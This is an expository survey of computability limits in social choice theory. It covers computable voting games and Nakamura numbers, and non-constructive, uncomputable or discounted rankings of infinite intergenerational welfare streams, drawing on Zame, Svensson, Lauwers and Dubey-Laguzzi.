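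To see why, suppose that a coalition S wins but that, for every k, some finite losing coalition has the same members as S among the first k voters. For any program e, we can describe a coalition that matches S for as long as e runs. If e stops at step k, the coalition is one of the finite losing coalitions that match S on the first k voters. The coalition wins if e never stops and loses if it does, so a program that decided which coalitions win would solve the halting problem. The proof for losing coalitions is similar, and one more short step extends the result from finite to infinite coalitions.

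### Polling as a second proof of the dictator theorem

This result gives another proof that a computable Arrovian rule has a dictator, and Mihara had already proved the part of the result that this proof uses. Under any Arrovian rule, the whole population is a winning coalition. If the rule is computable, then for some number k, every coalition containing the first k voters wins, including the coalition of only those k voters. But a free ultrafilter contains no finite coalitions, so the winning coalitions can't form one, and the rule has a dictator.

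The planner in Mihara's framework receives a program that describes the votes. For simple games, studying this program doesn't let the planner decide any game that it couldn't decide by asking voters one at a time. Kumabe and Mihara (2011) note in *Computability of simple games* that a game is computable exactly when a machine can decide it by polling. The machine reads an endless sequence that shows, voter by voter, who belongs to the coalition, and it must eventually stop with the right answer. Voters it hasn't reached by then can't affect the result.

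### A computable game with no fixed electorate

The number of voters a program needs to check can vary between coalitions. Kumabe and Mihara constructed a computable game in which no finite number is enough for every coalition. *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* (Kumabe and Mihara, 2008) gives a version that also has no dictator and no *veto player*, meaning a voter who belongs to every winning coalition.

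This version is in essence a majority vote among voter 0, voter 1 and a third voter who depends on the coalition. If voters 0 and 1 both belong to the coalition, it wins, and if neither does, it loses. If they are on opposite sides, the planner finds a tie-breaker as follows:

1. Run all programs in rotation, each on its own number, and wait for any of them to answer yes or no.
2. When program n answers, treat "yes" as a guess that voter n is on the same side as voter 0, and "no" as a guess that voter n is on the other side.
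3. Stop at the first correct guess. That voter breaks the tie.

The search always ends, because some program correctly decides who is on voter 0's side. That program gives the right answer for its own number, so the search stops there if it hasn't stopped earlier. But the search can take arbitrarily long, because for any finite number of guesses, there is a coalition that a program can describe for which they are all wrong. If the game also had to handle coalitions that no program can describe, every guess might be wrong and the search might never end.

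Nobody has a veto, because voters 0 and 1 together can win without anyone else, and either can win without the other if the tie-breaker agrees. Adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. Either a coalition or its complement wins, but never both, so the game always settles a choice between two alternatives if nobody is indifferent.

For such choices, computability rules out surprisingly little. Kumabe and Mihara examined all 16 combinations of four standard properties:

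- Adding members to a winning coalition never makes it lose.
- A coalition and its complement never both win.
- A coalition and its complement never both lose.
- There is no veto player.

Among games that don't depend on a fixed, finite group, every combination that occurs in an uncomputable game also occurs in a computable one.

### Three or more alternatives

With more alternatives, cycles become possible. A simple game's *Nakamura number* is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common, or infinity if there is a veto player. Kenjiro Nakamura proved in 1979 that some alternative is always unbeaten exactly when the number of alternatives is finite and smaller than the game's Nakamura number. Kumabe and Mihara extended the theorem to games defined only on a restricted family of coalitions, such as the computable ones.

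Consider four voters and a rule that requires three of them to agree. Each winning coalition leaves out at most one voter, so it takes four coalitions to leave out everyone, and the Nakamura number is four. With four alternatives, the voters can produce a cycle:

| Voter | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 0 | B, C, D, A |
| 1 | C, D, A, B |
| 2 | D, A, B, C |
| 3 | A, B, C, D |

Everyone except voter 0 prefers A to B, everyone except voter 1 prefers B to C, everyone except voter 2 prefers C to D, and everyone except voter 3 prefers D to A, so every alternative loses to another. The same construction works for any game that has no veto player and has a finite Nakamura number, because each person's ranking can break the cycle at a comparison whose supporting coalition leaves that person out.

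With only three alternatives, the four-voter rule can't produce a cycle. A cycle would require three winning coalitions, one for each step. Any three winning coalitions share a voter, whose own preferences would then have to form a cycle.

A computable game without a veto player has a finite Nakamura number. By the polling result, some finite coalition wins. Suppose it has ten members. Since no one has a veto, each of them is left out of some winning coalition. Those ten coalitions and the original one have no member in common, so the Nakamura number is at most eleven. Free ultrafilters, by contrast, have infinite Nakamura numbers and produce no cycles, however many alternatives are ranked.

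The limit is much stricter if a coalition and its complement can never both lose. Kumabe and Mihara show that the Nakamura number of a computable game without a veto player is then at most three, so the game is guaranteed to avoid cycles only when there are two alternatives. To see this, take two different winning coalitions that would each lose if any members left. Their overlap is smaller than either, so it loses, and everyone outside the overlap forms a winning coalition. These three winning coalitions have no member in common.

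A rule that chooses safely among three or more alternatives must therefore leave some votes undecided, as the four-voter rule does when the voters split two against two. The required majority also grows with the number of alternatives. If finitely many voters have equal votes, a rule that always leaves one of m alternatives unbeaten must require more than (m − 1)/m of them to agree, which is more than 99 percent for 100 alternatives.

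Kumabe and Mihara (2010) prove in *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* that the limit is the same even if individuals' preferences can contain cycles, as long as each individual has at least one alternative to which they prefer no other.

### Transitive preferences with undecided votes

A more modest change would keep strict social preferences transitive but allow society to have no preference between some alternatives. For example, society could prefer x to y only if all but finitely many voters do. This rule has no veto player and never produces a cycle, but it leaves society with no preference when even-numbered voters disagree with odd-numbered ones. It is computable on the restricted votes with listed exceptions, but not on all describable votes, because no finite coalition wins. Economists have proposed similarly incomplete rankings for infinite streams of welfare.

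The problem affects every rule of this kind. If strict preferences are always transitive, and adding members never makes a winning coalition lose, then the overlap of any two winning coalitions also wins. Mihara shows that a game with these properties is computable only if its results depend on a fixed, finite group. In effect, society prefers x to y exactly when everyone in a fixed, finite group does, so an oligarchy replaces the dictator and each member has a veto.

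### Computable games treat voters unequally

Free ultrafilters give the same result when finitely many voters trade places. Computable games don't have even this weak form of anonymity, provided that the whole population wins and the empty coalition loses. Kumabe and Mihara prove this with the polling result. Because the whole population wins, the first k voters win by themselves for some k. Because the empty coalition loses, there is some j for which every coalition containing none of the first j voters loses. A coalition of k voters all numbered above j therefore loses, although it is the same size as the winning coalition of the first k voters.

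This inequality is severe when people are numbered in order of birth, because everyone born before a certain date can jointly impose any choice on all later generations and block any choice those generations all want. A free ultrafilter has the opposite fault, since it lets later generations overrule any finite number of earlier ones.

Mihara shows that computable games also can't give equal power to coalitions with equal shares of the population if each individual's share is zero. Every finite coalition then has the same share as the empty one, but some finite coalitions win. Mihara concludes that computable games don't belong among the "nice" infinite games, in which finitely many players shouldn't matter.

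The inequality is easier to accept if the "voters" are not people. Kumabe and Mihara suggest that they could be criteria for a decision, each giving a ranking of the alternatives. Nobody expects all criteria to count equally, and it seems reasonable that a decision should depend on finitely many of them, even if the number isn't known in advance.

The costs of each escape are as follows:

| Change | Cost |
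|---|---|
| Allow only votes with a finite list of exceptions | No disagreement can last forever, and someone has to know where the exceptions end |
| Also allow repeating patterns | The rule favors some infinite groups arbitrarily, and a tiny recurring minority can overrule everyone else |
| Allow cycles | With three or more alternatives, every one may lose to another, and a finite group can overrule everyone else |
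| Avoid cycles by leaving some votes undecided | The rule works only up to a fixed number of alternatives, and a finite group can still overrule everyone else |
| Require transitive strict preferences for any number of alternatives | Every member of some finite group has a veto, and nobody else's preferences count |

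## Can endless streams of welfare be ranked impartially by an explicit rule?

Arrow's conditions let a rule use only how each individual ranks the options, not how much anyone gains or loses. Economists who study the distant future usually allow more information, assuming that each generation's welfare can be measured by a number and that these numbers are comparable. For a finite population, this removes Arrow's problem, because adding up everyone's welfare gives a complete ranking that responds to every improvement and treats everybody alike. In an endless future the totals are often infinite, so economists have had to look for another way to rank the possibilities.

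A *welfare stream* is an infinite list of the welfare levels of successive generations. Most of the results below allow any welfare level from 0 to 1, but some allow only 0 and 1. A ranking of streams is *complete* if, for any two streams, it ranks one above the other or ranks them equally.

### Pareto and anonymity

The Pareto principle comes in several strengths:

- *Strong Pareto*: a stream is better if at least one generation is better off and none is worse off.
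- *Intermediate Pareto*: a stream is better if infinitely many generations are better off and none is worse off.
- *Weak Pareto*: a stream is better if every generation is better off.

Equal treatment of generations has a long history in utilitarian thought. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible". The usual formal version of equal treatment is *finite anonymity*, which requires that a stream keep its rank when finitely many generations swap positions. Discounting violates this requirement because a benefit counts for less when it moves from the first generation to the tenth.

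It may seem arbitrary to allow only finitely many swaps. But full anonymity, which allows any rearrangement, contradicts strong Pareto. Suppose the even-numbered generations have welfare 1 and the others have 0:

0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...

Now raise the first generation's welfare to 1:

1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...

Strong Pareto ranks the new stream higher. But both streams contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can rearrange one into the other by matching the nth 1 in one stream with the nth 1 in the other, and doing the same for the 0s. Full anonymity therefore requires us to rank the two streams equally.

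Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, shows that under full anonymity, a future in which 99 of every 100 generations have welfare 1 is no better than one in which only one in every 100 does. Full anonymity even contradicts weak Pareto if there are enough welfare levels. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel showed this using a list of levels with no lowest and no highest, with one generation at each level. If every generation moves up to the next level, everyone is better off, but each level still occurs exactly once, so full anonymity ranks the two futures equally.

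Some conditions are stronger than finite anonymity but weaker than full anonymity. One of them also requires a tie between 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., and is compatible with strong Pareto. The negative results below assume only finite anonymity, so they also apply to these stronger conditions.

### No continuous ranking and no scores

In 1965 Peter Diamond published a theorem, which he credited to Yaari, that no complete ranking can satisfy strong Pareto, finite anonymity and continuity. Continuity means roughly that a strict preference survives any small enough change in everyone's welfare.

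Continuity would let us give every stream a score. We can compare any stream x with constant streams, in which every generation has the same welfare c. The constant stream is no better than x when c is 0 and no worse when c is 1. A continuous ranking can't jump past x as c rises, so some constant stream ties with x. By the Pareto principle only one does, so we can use its c as x's score, and better streams will have higher scores.

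Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no *numerical welfare function* (a rule that gives each stream a real number) satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, whether or not the ranking is continuous. Their proof works even if the only welfare levels are 0 and 1.

List all the fractions between 0 and 1, for example as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5 and so on, and assign one to each generation. For any real number r between 0 and 1, define a stream in which a generation has welfare 1 if its fraction is below r, and 0 otherwise. Then improve this stream by raising its first 0 to 1. The table shows part of the result for r = 0.3 and r = 0.4:

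| Stream | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 3/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| r = 0.3, improved | **1** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| r = 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| r = 0.4, first two swapped | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The improved stream for 0.3 scores higher than the original, by strong Pareto. The stream for 0.4 scores higher still. Swapping its first two generations doesn't change its score, and after the swap no generation is worse off than in the improved stream for 0.3, while infinitely many, such as the one assigned 3/8, are better off.

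The same reasoning applies to any two values of r. Each r therefore has its own gap on the number line, between the scores of its original and improved streams, and these gaps never overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, so there can't be more gaps than fractions. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so they can't all have their own gap.

Neither result excludes an explicit ranking. Dictionary order on pairs of real numbers, which compares the first numbers and uses the second to break ties, is easy to describe even though numerical scores can't represent it. Continuity is also a questionable requirement, because it depends on how distance between streams is defined. Lauwers points out that under one extreme definition, every ranking is continuous. Lars-Gunnar Svensson used a less extreme one. According to *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity* (2024),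 Banerjee and Mitra later showed that, within a certain class, his definition gives the weakest notion of closeness compatible with strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

### Svensson's complete ranking

Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking with strong Pareto and finite anonymity exists. The proof starts with an incomplete ranking that puts stream y above stream x if rearranging finitely many generations in y makes it better than x by strong Pareto. This ranking has no cycles, because rearranging finitely many generations leaves their total welfare unchanged and so can't make a stream better than itself.

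Many pairs of streams remain unranked. One example is 1, 0, 0, 0, ... and ½, ½, 0, 0, ..., because each stream is better for someone however we rearrange them. Edward Szpilrajn proved that some complete ranking keeps every preference in the incomplete one. His proof uses the axiom of choice because, as with free ultrafilters, there are too many undecided cases to settle one at a time.

A free ultrafilter gives another complete ranking, this time with the dates in place of voters. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, ranks x at least as high as y if the set of dates by which x's running total is at least as high as y's is "large". This ranking satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity, but it has the same arbitrariness as the voting rules. Consider these two streams:

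| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream x | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stream y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lead of x in running total | +½ | −½ | +½ | −½ | +½ | −½ |

If the pattern continues, x leads at every odd date and y at every even date. The ranking then depends on whether the odd or the even numbers count as large under the ultrafilter.

In 2003 Fleurbaey and Michel conjectured that no explicit description, meaning one that avoids the axiom of choice and similar devices, could give a complete ranking of endless welfare streams that satisfies finite anonymity and even weak Pareto.

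### Zame's zero-one argument

In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Zame (2007) used probability theory to confirm the conjecture. The argument is simplest when welfare can only be 0 or 1 and the ranking satisfies strong Pareto.

Let x and y be two random streams, with a fair coin deciding each generation's welfare. The ranking is *measurable* if there is a well-defined probability that x ranks at least as high as y. Ordinary ways of describing a ranking produce measurable ones. Zame showed that assuming measurability leads to a contradiction:

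1. By the *Hewitt–Savage zero-one law*, if rearranging finitely many terms of a random stream never affects whether an event happens, that event has probability 0 or 1. By finite anonymity, rearranging x or y never affects whether y ranks above x. Applying the law first to y and then to x shows that y ranks above x with probability 0 or 1.
2. The two streams are produced in the same way, so x ranks above y with the same probability. These probabilities can't both be 1, so they are both 0, and two random streams almost always tie.
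3. There must then be some particular stream that ties with almost every other stream. Take a random stream and reverse its first generation's welfare, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The altered stream is just as random as the original, so both almost certainly tie with that particular stream, and hence with each other. But they differ only in one generation's welfare, so strong Pareto ranks one of them higher.

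When welfare can take any value from 0 to 1, weak Pareto is enough. Zame raises every generation's welfare slightly instead of changing just one generation's. We could raise the first generation's welfare by 1/8, the second's by 1/32, the third's by 1/128 and so on, in streams where each generation's welfare is below the maximum by at least twice its increase. About 69 percent of random streams qualify, and almost all of them tie with the stream found before. The raised streams also make up about 69 percent of all streams, and almost all of them must rank above that stream. No stream can both tie with it and rank above it, yet the streams that tie and the streams that rank above would together make up more than 100 percent of all streams, which is impossible.

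Every ranking that satisfies the conditions is non-measurable. Robert Solovay showed in 1970 that the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, even with dependent choice added, are consistent with every set of real numbers being measurable. Those axioms therefore can't prove that Svensson's kind of ranking exists, even though they are enough for almost all of economics and classical analysis. They can't disprove it either, because such a ranking exists if the full axiom of choice holds.

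Zame also proved that, even with the axiom of choice, no one can write a set-theoretic formula that defines a ranking and then prove from the standard axioms that this ranking satisfies finite anonymity and weak Pareto. The theorem leaves open whether some formula defines a suitable ranking without anyone being able to prove that it does. In Kurt Gödel's "constructible universe", a formula orders all streams so that one can carry out Svensson's completion in a definite sequence. The standard axioms are consistent with every set belonging to that universe, but they don't imply it.

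Lauwers borrows a comparison from the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who said that a non-constructive proof announces a treasure without disclosing its location. Lauwers adds that in this case, with certainty, nobody will ever disclose it. That is slightly too strong as a claim about formulas, since a formula might define the required ranking even though nobody can prove that it does. This makes little difference to the choice of a policy, because a planner who can't establish that a rule is impartial has no good reason to adopt it for its impartiality.

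### Ramsey sets, Baire sets and the axiom of choice

Lauwers independently reached a similar conclusion through combinatorics instead of probability. Here a *non-Ramsey* set replaces the non-measurable set. A non-Ramsey set is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and some outside it.

A ranking yields one as follows. Each infinite set of dates defines two welfare streams. The first stream has welfare 1 from the first date until just before the second, 0 until just before the third, then 1 again, and so on. The second stream has welfare 1 from the second date until just before the third, from the fourth until just before the fifth, and so on. The collection consists of the sets of dates for which the second stream ranks higher.

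Deleting the first date almost exactly exchanges the two streams, so a set in the collection has an infinite subset outside it. Lauwers shows that deleting dates from a set outside the collection can always produce an infinite subset inside it. Adrian Mathias proved in 1977 that no non-Ramsey set exists in Solovay's model, so again the ranking's existence cannot be proved without a stronger form of choice. The concept goes back to a theorem that Ramsey presented to the London Mathematical Society in 1928, the year of his essay against discounting.

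For welfare levels 0 and 1, Lauwers's theorem assumes only intermediate Pareto, whereas Zame's assumes strong Pareto. For welfare levels from 0 to 1, Zame's theorem is stronger because it assumes only weak Pareto. In *Fleurbaey–Michel conjecture on equitable weak Paretian social welfare order*, Dubey (2011) showed that every ranking with weak Pareto and finite anonymity is non-constructive exactly when the set of welfare levels contains a subset ordered like the integers, with no lowest or highest level. The levels from 0 to 1 contain such a subset, such as ..., 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ...

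A third version of the result uses topology. In *Social welfare relations and irregular sets*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2023) show that if a complete ranking satisfies finite anonymity and a suitable Pareto condition, then there is a set without the *Baire property*. A set has this property if it differs from an open set only by a topologically negligible set.

The Baire result removes an assumption. Solovay's model is available only if the existence of an "inaccessible cardinal", a kind of very large infinite number, is consistent with the standard axioms. Saharon Shelah proved in 1984 that this assumption is necessary if all sets of real numbers are to be measurable, but not if they only need to have the Baire property. The Baire result therefore shows that the ranking's existence can't be proved from the usual axioms of analysis, assuming only that the standard axioms are consistent.

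The implication doesn't work in reverse. Dubey and Laguzzi describe a mathematical universe that contains non-measurable sets, non-Ramsey sets and sets without the Baire property, but no complete ranking of 0–1 streams that satisfies finite anonymity and intermediate Pareto. Such a ranking therefore requires more of the axiom of choice than any of these irregular sets do. Fatalini and Serafin showed that it requires less than a non-dictatorial Arrovian rule does.

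### An error in Zame's first theorem

Theorem 1 of Zame's article is false. Zame claims there that any strict ranking with finite anonymity, complete or not, leaves almost all pairs of streams without a strict preference. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, give a counterexample that also satisfies strong Pareto and strictly ranks almost all pairs.

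Greinecker and Nielsen make a small change to Svensson's proof. Finite anonymity requires a tie between any two streams that are finite rearrangements of each other, so they first group such streams together. They then extend the incomplete ranking of these groups to a complete one, using a version of Szpilrajn's theorem that never creates a tie between different groups, as Svensson's version might. The only ties are therefore within groups. A stream has only as many finite rearrangements as there are whole numbers, so the probability that a random stream is one of them is zero.

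The mistake in Zame's proof concerns *inner measure*. The inner measure of a set is the largest probability of any measurable set contained in it. Zame correctly shows that the set of pairs in which x ranks above y has inner measure zero, and so does the set in which y ranks above x. He then concludes that the union of the two sets also has inner measure zero. This would be right for measurable sets, because their probabilities add up. But two non-measurable sets can together cover almost everything even though neither contains a measurable set with positive probability, and this happens in the counterexample.

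Zame's other theorems are correct. Greinecker and Nielsen, in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, a correction forthcoming in the journal that published Zame's article, explain that he uses Theorem 1 only after assuming, for the sake of contradiction, that the ranking is measurable. Under that assumption, the two sets are also measurable, so their probabilities can be added. Zame's article suggested that the problem with these rankings is that they almost never express a preference. The ranking in the new example almost always expresses one, but there is no definite probability that it ranks x above y.

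Some summaries repeat the false theorem. West (2015), in *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics*, a forum post written for effective altruists, reports that under finite anonymity "almost always we can't tell which of two populations is better". Svensson used the axiom of choice to prove that a suitable ranking exists. Its existence is independent of the axioms only if we use dependent choice instead. West mistakenly says that it is independent of the standard axioms plus the axiom of choice, and so concludes that we can't prove that a satisfactory ethical system exists.

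If a ranking with finite anonymity is measurable, as explicit proposals in economics typically are, then for almost every pair of random streams it does not strictly prefer either one. For example, a rule might compare the streams' running totals. When both streams are drawn at random from the same distribution, the lead keeps changing forever, so neither stream stays ahead permanently.

Even this weaker statement depends on how one picks the streams. "Almost all pairs" refers to streams drawn from the same distribution, which isn't a realistic model of the choices planners face. Suppose welfare is always 0 or 1, and each generation has a 60 percent chance of welfare 1 under one policy and a 50 percent chance under another. The first policy's running total then almost certainly stays ahead eventually, so comparing running totals ranks nearly every such pair.

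### Non-constructive and uncomputable rankings

A program is an explicit description, so no program can compute a ranking that has no explicit description. Zame's theorem gives a stronger result for rankings of all 0–1 streams. If a program could compare any two such streams by looking up as many generations as it needed and then stopping with an answer, its ranking would be measurable, and by the theorem it couldn't satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. This holds regardless of what anyone can prove about the program. Giving the program a halting oracle or a finiteness oracle wouldn't help, because the ranking would still be measurable.

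Some explicit rankings are uncomputable. Suppose the welfare levels are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and we rank streams by the welfare of the worst-off generation. Lauwers uses this ranking to show that the possible welfare levels matter. The ranking is complete and fully anonymous, and it satisfies weak Pareto because raising every generation's welfare also raises the lowest level. Its definition doesn't require the axiom of choice.

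But no program can carry out this ranking for all streams that a program can generate. Take any program e, and let every generation have welfare 1, except that if e stops at step t, generation t has welfare 0. A program can generate this stream one generation at a time. The stream ranks below the stream of all 1s if e ever stops, and ties with it otherwise, so a program that compared the two could solve the halting problem.

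Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, construct a more sensitive ranking that is further from being computable. Their Pareto condition requires a stream to rank higher if nobody is worse off and all but finitely many generations are better off. When the levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the stream with fewer generations at level 1 ranks higher. If those numbers are equal and finite, the numbers at level 2 are compared, and so on. Streams with infinitely many generations at level 1 all tie for last place. Deciding whether a stream is one of these is as hard as the finiteness problem.

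This ranking even has numerical scores. Dubey and Laguzzi prove that scores satisfying their condition and finite anonymity exist for exactly those sets of welfare levels that Dubey had identified as allowing an explicit ranking. They also prove that for all other sets, every ranking with the two properties is non-constructive. However, a ranking can have numerical scores even if nobody can construct it. Dubey and Mitra (2014), in *On Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders on Infinite Utility Streams*, give an example that satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, which favors transfers from better-off to worse-off generations. The scores for that ranking can't be explicitly described either.

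Restricting the streams also changes the answer, as restricting the coalitions did for voting. If a planner considers only streams that some program can generate, the planner can list them, because there are no more of them than there are programs. The planner can then go through all the pairs in a fixed order and settle each pair that earlier decisions have left open in favor of the stream listed first. This gives an explicit complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity, without the axiom of choice. The ranking is still uncomputable, because a stream that has welfare 1 only at the step where program e stops, and 0 everywhere else, must rank above the all-0 stream exactly when e stops.

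## Which rankings of an endless future can a machine compute?

No explicit rule can compare every pair of welfare streams, satisfy strong Pareto and treat generations alike. Economists who want an explicit rule have therefore proposed several that each give up one of these requirements. But a rule can be explicitly defined without being computable, and a program can compute only some of the proposed rules, even if approximation is allowed.

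### Two choices under five rules

Lauwers describes a society that depends on a forest. If every generation cuts at a moderate rate, each has welfare 0.25 forever. Under a second plan, some number of generations hold back and have welfare 0.1, the same number then cut as fast as they can and have welfare 1, and every later generation has 0 because the forest is gone. Here, each of the first two phases lasts eight generations. The table also compares the streams x = ½, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and y = 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., which alternate in having the larger running total.

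| Rule | Conserve or exhaust the forest? | x or y? |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, factor 0.9 | Exhaust (3.02 to 2.50) | x (4.76 to 4.74) |
| Overtaking | Conserve (ahead for good from generation 36) | No ranking |
| Overtaking, checked at regular intervals | Conserve | y |
| Long-run average | Conserve (0.25 to 0) | Tie (0.5 each) |
| Mixed rule, 20% weight on the long run | Conserve (0.250 to 0.242) | x (0.381 to 0.379) |

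A discounted sum counts the first generation's welfare in full, multiplies the second's by a factor such as 0.9, the third's by 0.9², and so on. It ranks every pair of welfare streams and satisfies strong Pareto, but violates equal treatment. Tjalling Koopmans showed that a planner who accepts five conditions must use a rule of this form. One condition is *stationarity*, which says that if two streams start with the same welfare, deleting the first generation from both doesn't change their ranking. Koopmans preferred equal treatment on ethical grounds, but called the neglect of distant generations under discounting "perhaps a pity, but not a sin".

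Koopmans's conditions don't determine the discount factor, and the choice has a large effect. At a discount rate of 1.4 percent per period, a dollar invested today has to return about $16 after 200 periods to be worthwhile, compared with $206 at 2.7 percent. A lower rate doesn't guarantee that conserving the forest ranks first. With a factor of 0.999, conservation easily beats the plan with eight-generation phases but loses to one with 798-generation phases.

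Under *overtaking*, a stream is at least as good as another if its running total is at least as high from some date onward. This rule satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity, but it leaves many pairs unranked, including x and y. It also implies that a permanent gain for later generations, however small, outweighs any sacrifice by the first generation.

A planner can rank more pairs by checking the totals only at regular intervals. At every even date, y's total exceeds x's by ½, so y ranks higher. Lauwers notes that this version is still explicit and treats generations more equally, since it ties 1, 0, 1, 0, ... with 0, 1, 0, 1, .... However, this stronger form of anonymity can't be combined with both strong Pareto and stationarity, and the rule still leaves some pairs unranked.

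The long-run average is the limit of the average welfare of the first n generations as n grows. For some streams these averages don't converge, so the rule uses their *lower limit* instead, the lowest value they keep coming arbitrarily close to. This rule ranks every pair of streams and satisfies finite anonymity, but it violates strong Pareto, because raising the welfare of the first million generations from 0 to 1 doesn't change a stream's ranking.

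The economist Graciela Chichilnisky objected that discounting is a "dictatorship of the present", because when it ranks one stream above another, changes that affect only sufficiently distant generations can't reverse the ranking. She also objected to the long-run average as a "dictatorship of the future", because changes to any finite number of early generations can't reverse its rankings. In 1996 she proved that a continuous ranking that avoids both dictatorships and satisfies Koopmans's independence condition must add a weighted sum over generations to a term that depends only on the long run.

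That second term brings back the problem of non-constructive rules. It has to be additive, meaning its value for the sum of two streams is the sum of its values for each, and Lauwers shows that such terms have no explicit description. Replacing it with the lower limit of welfare makes the rule explicit but not additive. The lower limit is 0 for both 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., but 1 for their sum. The mixed rule in the table gives a weight of 20 percent to this lower limit and 80 percent to a tenth of the discounted sum. It favors conserving the forest only because the lower limit's weight is above about 17 percent.

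### Discounting by the chance of extinction

Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, base their case for discounting on the risk of human extinction, not on caring less about later people. They start from a standard thought experiment in which an impartial judge has an equal chance of being any member of society. No such lottery exists when there are infinitely many possible people, so they weight each generation by the probability that humanity survives long enough for it to exist. Everyone then has the same chance of selection, given that their generation exists.

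This works exactly when the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. For a constant population with a 10 percent chance of extinction in each generation, the result is a discounted sum with a factor of 0.9. The expected number of people can be infinite even if extinction is certain to happen eventually, as with a constant population whose probability of surviving to generation t is 1/t.

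Extinction discounting violates finite anonymity, as all discounting does, but it has a better justification than impatience, since later generations may never exist. The discount rate also becomes a factual matter. Chichilnisky and colleagues base it only on hazards that people can't influence, such as supervolcanoes and the aging of the sun. Those hazards would justify a much lower rate than 10 percent per generation. They also suggest interpreting the mixed rule's weight on the long run as the probability that extinction never happens.

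### Weaker Pareto conditions

Another approach keeps finite anonymity and completeness but only requires a stream to rank higher when enough generations gain. In every case in the table, no generation loses.

| Who has to gain | When an explicit formula exists | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| One generation; infinitely many; or a share of the population that keeps returning to a positive level | Never, if there are at least two welfare levels | A ranking exists only by the axiom of choice |
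| A share that stays above some positive level, or approaches 100% | If there are finitely many welfare levels | Only by choice |
| All but finitely many generations, or all of them | If no set of levels is ordered like the integers | Only by choice |
| All generations, by at least some fixed amount | If the levels are bounded | |

In every case marked "only by choice", a numerical welfare function is impossible.

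The share of generations that gain from a change can keep returning to a positive level without staying above any positive level. Suppose the gainers are generations 2, 7 to 24, 121 to 720 and so on, with each block starting just after one factorial and ending at the next. They make up 86 percent of the first 720 generations but only 12 percent of the first 5,040, and the share keeps swinging between values ever closer to 100 percent and 0. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, prove that a rule can't be explicit if it has to count changes of this kind as improvements, even if welfare is always 0 or 1.

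With finitely many welfare levels, the long-run average works if the share of gainers has to stay above some positive level, as Petri showed in 2019. There is then a smallest possible gain, and if at least a tenth of the population gains, the average rises by at least a tenth of that amount. With infinitely many levels, the gains can shrink toward zero. If generation t's welfare rises from 1/(t + 1) to 1/t, everyone is better off, but the long-run average stays at 0. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2021), in *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto*, prove that no other formula solves this problem, even if the share of gainers has to approach 100 percent.

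Some infinite sets of welfare levels are possible if a ranking needs to rise only when everyone gains. In 2007, Basu and Mitra gave a rule for whole-number levels that ranks futures by their worst-off generation, and they showed that no numerical welfare function works when welfare can take any value from 0 to 1. Dubey and Laguzzi's ranking covers the case in which finitely many generations needn't gain. They list the last row of the table as impossible, but this must be a slip, because the lower limit of welfare satisfies finite anonymity and rises whenever everyone gains at least a fixed amount.

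### Equity between two generations

Some equity conditions concern narrowing gaps between generations. Suppose a change affects only two generations, and the worse-off one gains while the better-off one loses but stays ahead. *Hammond Equity* requires the new stream to be at least as good as the old one, however small the gain and large the loss. *Strong Equity* requires it to be strictly better. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders*, work out when each condition allows an explicit rule.

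The lower limit of welfare satisfies Hammond Equity on its own. No numerical welfare function satisfies both Hammond Equity and strong Pareto if there are more than three welfare levels, but an explicit ranking with both properties exists whenever every set of levels has a lowest member, as with the whole numbers. If the levels can fall forever, as in 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., the existence of a ranking with Hammond Equity and even weak Pareto can be proved only with the axiom of choice.

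The explicit ranking also satisfies Strong Equity, so it favors narrowing gaps between generations. To compare two streams, start with the lowest welfare level and find the first generation that is at that level in one stream but above it in the other. The stream where that generation does better ranks higher. If there is no such generation, the search repeats with the next level, this time looking for the first generation that is at or below that level in one stream but above it in the other. When welfare is always 0 or 1, this is dictionary order. The first generation's welfare then decides the ranking whenever it differs between the streams, so the rule doesn't treat generations alike.

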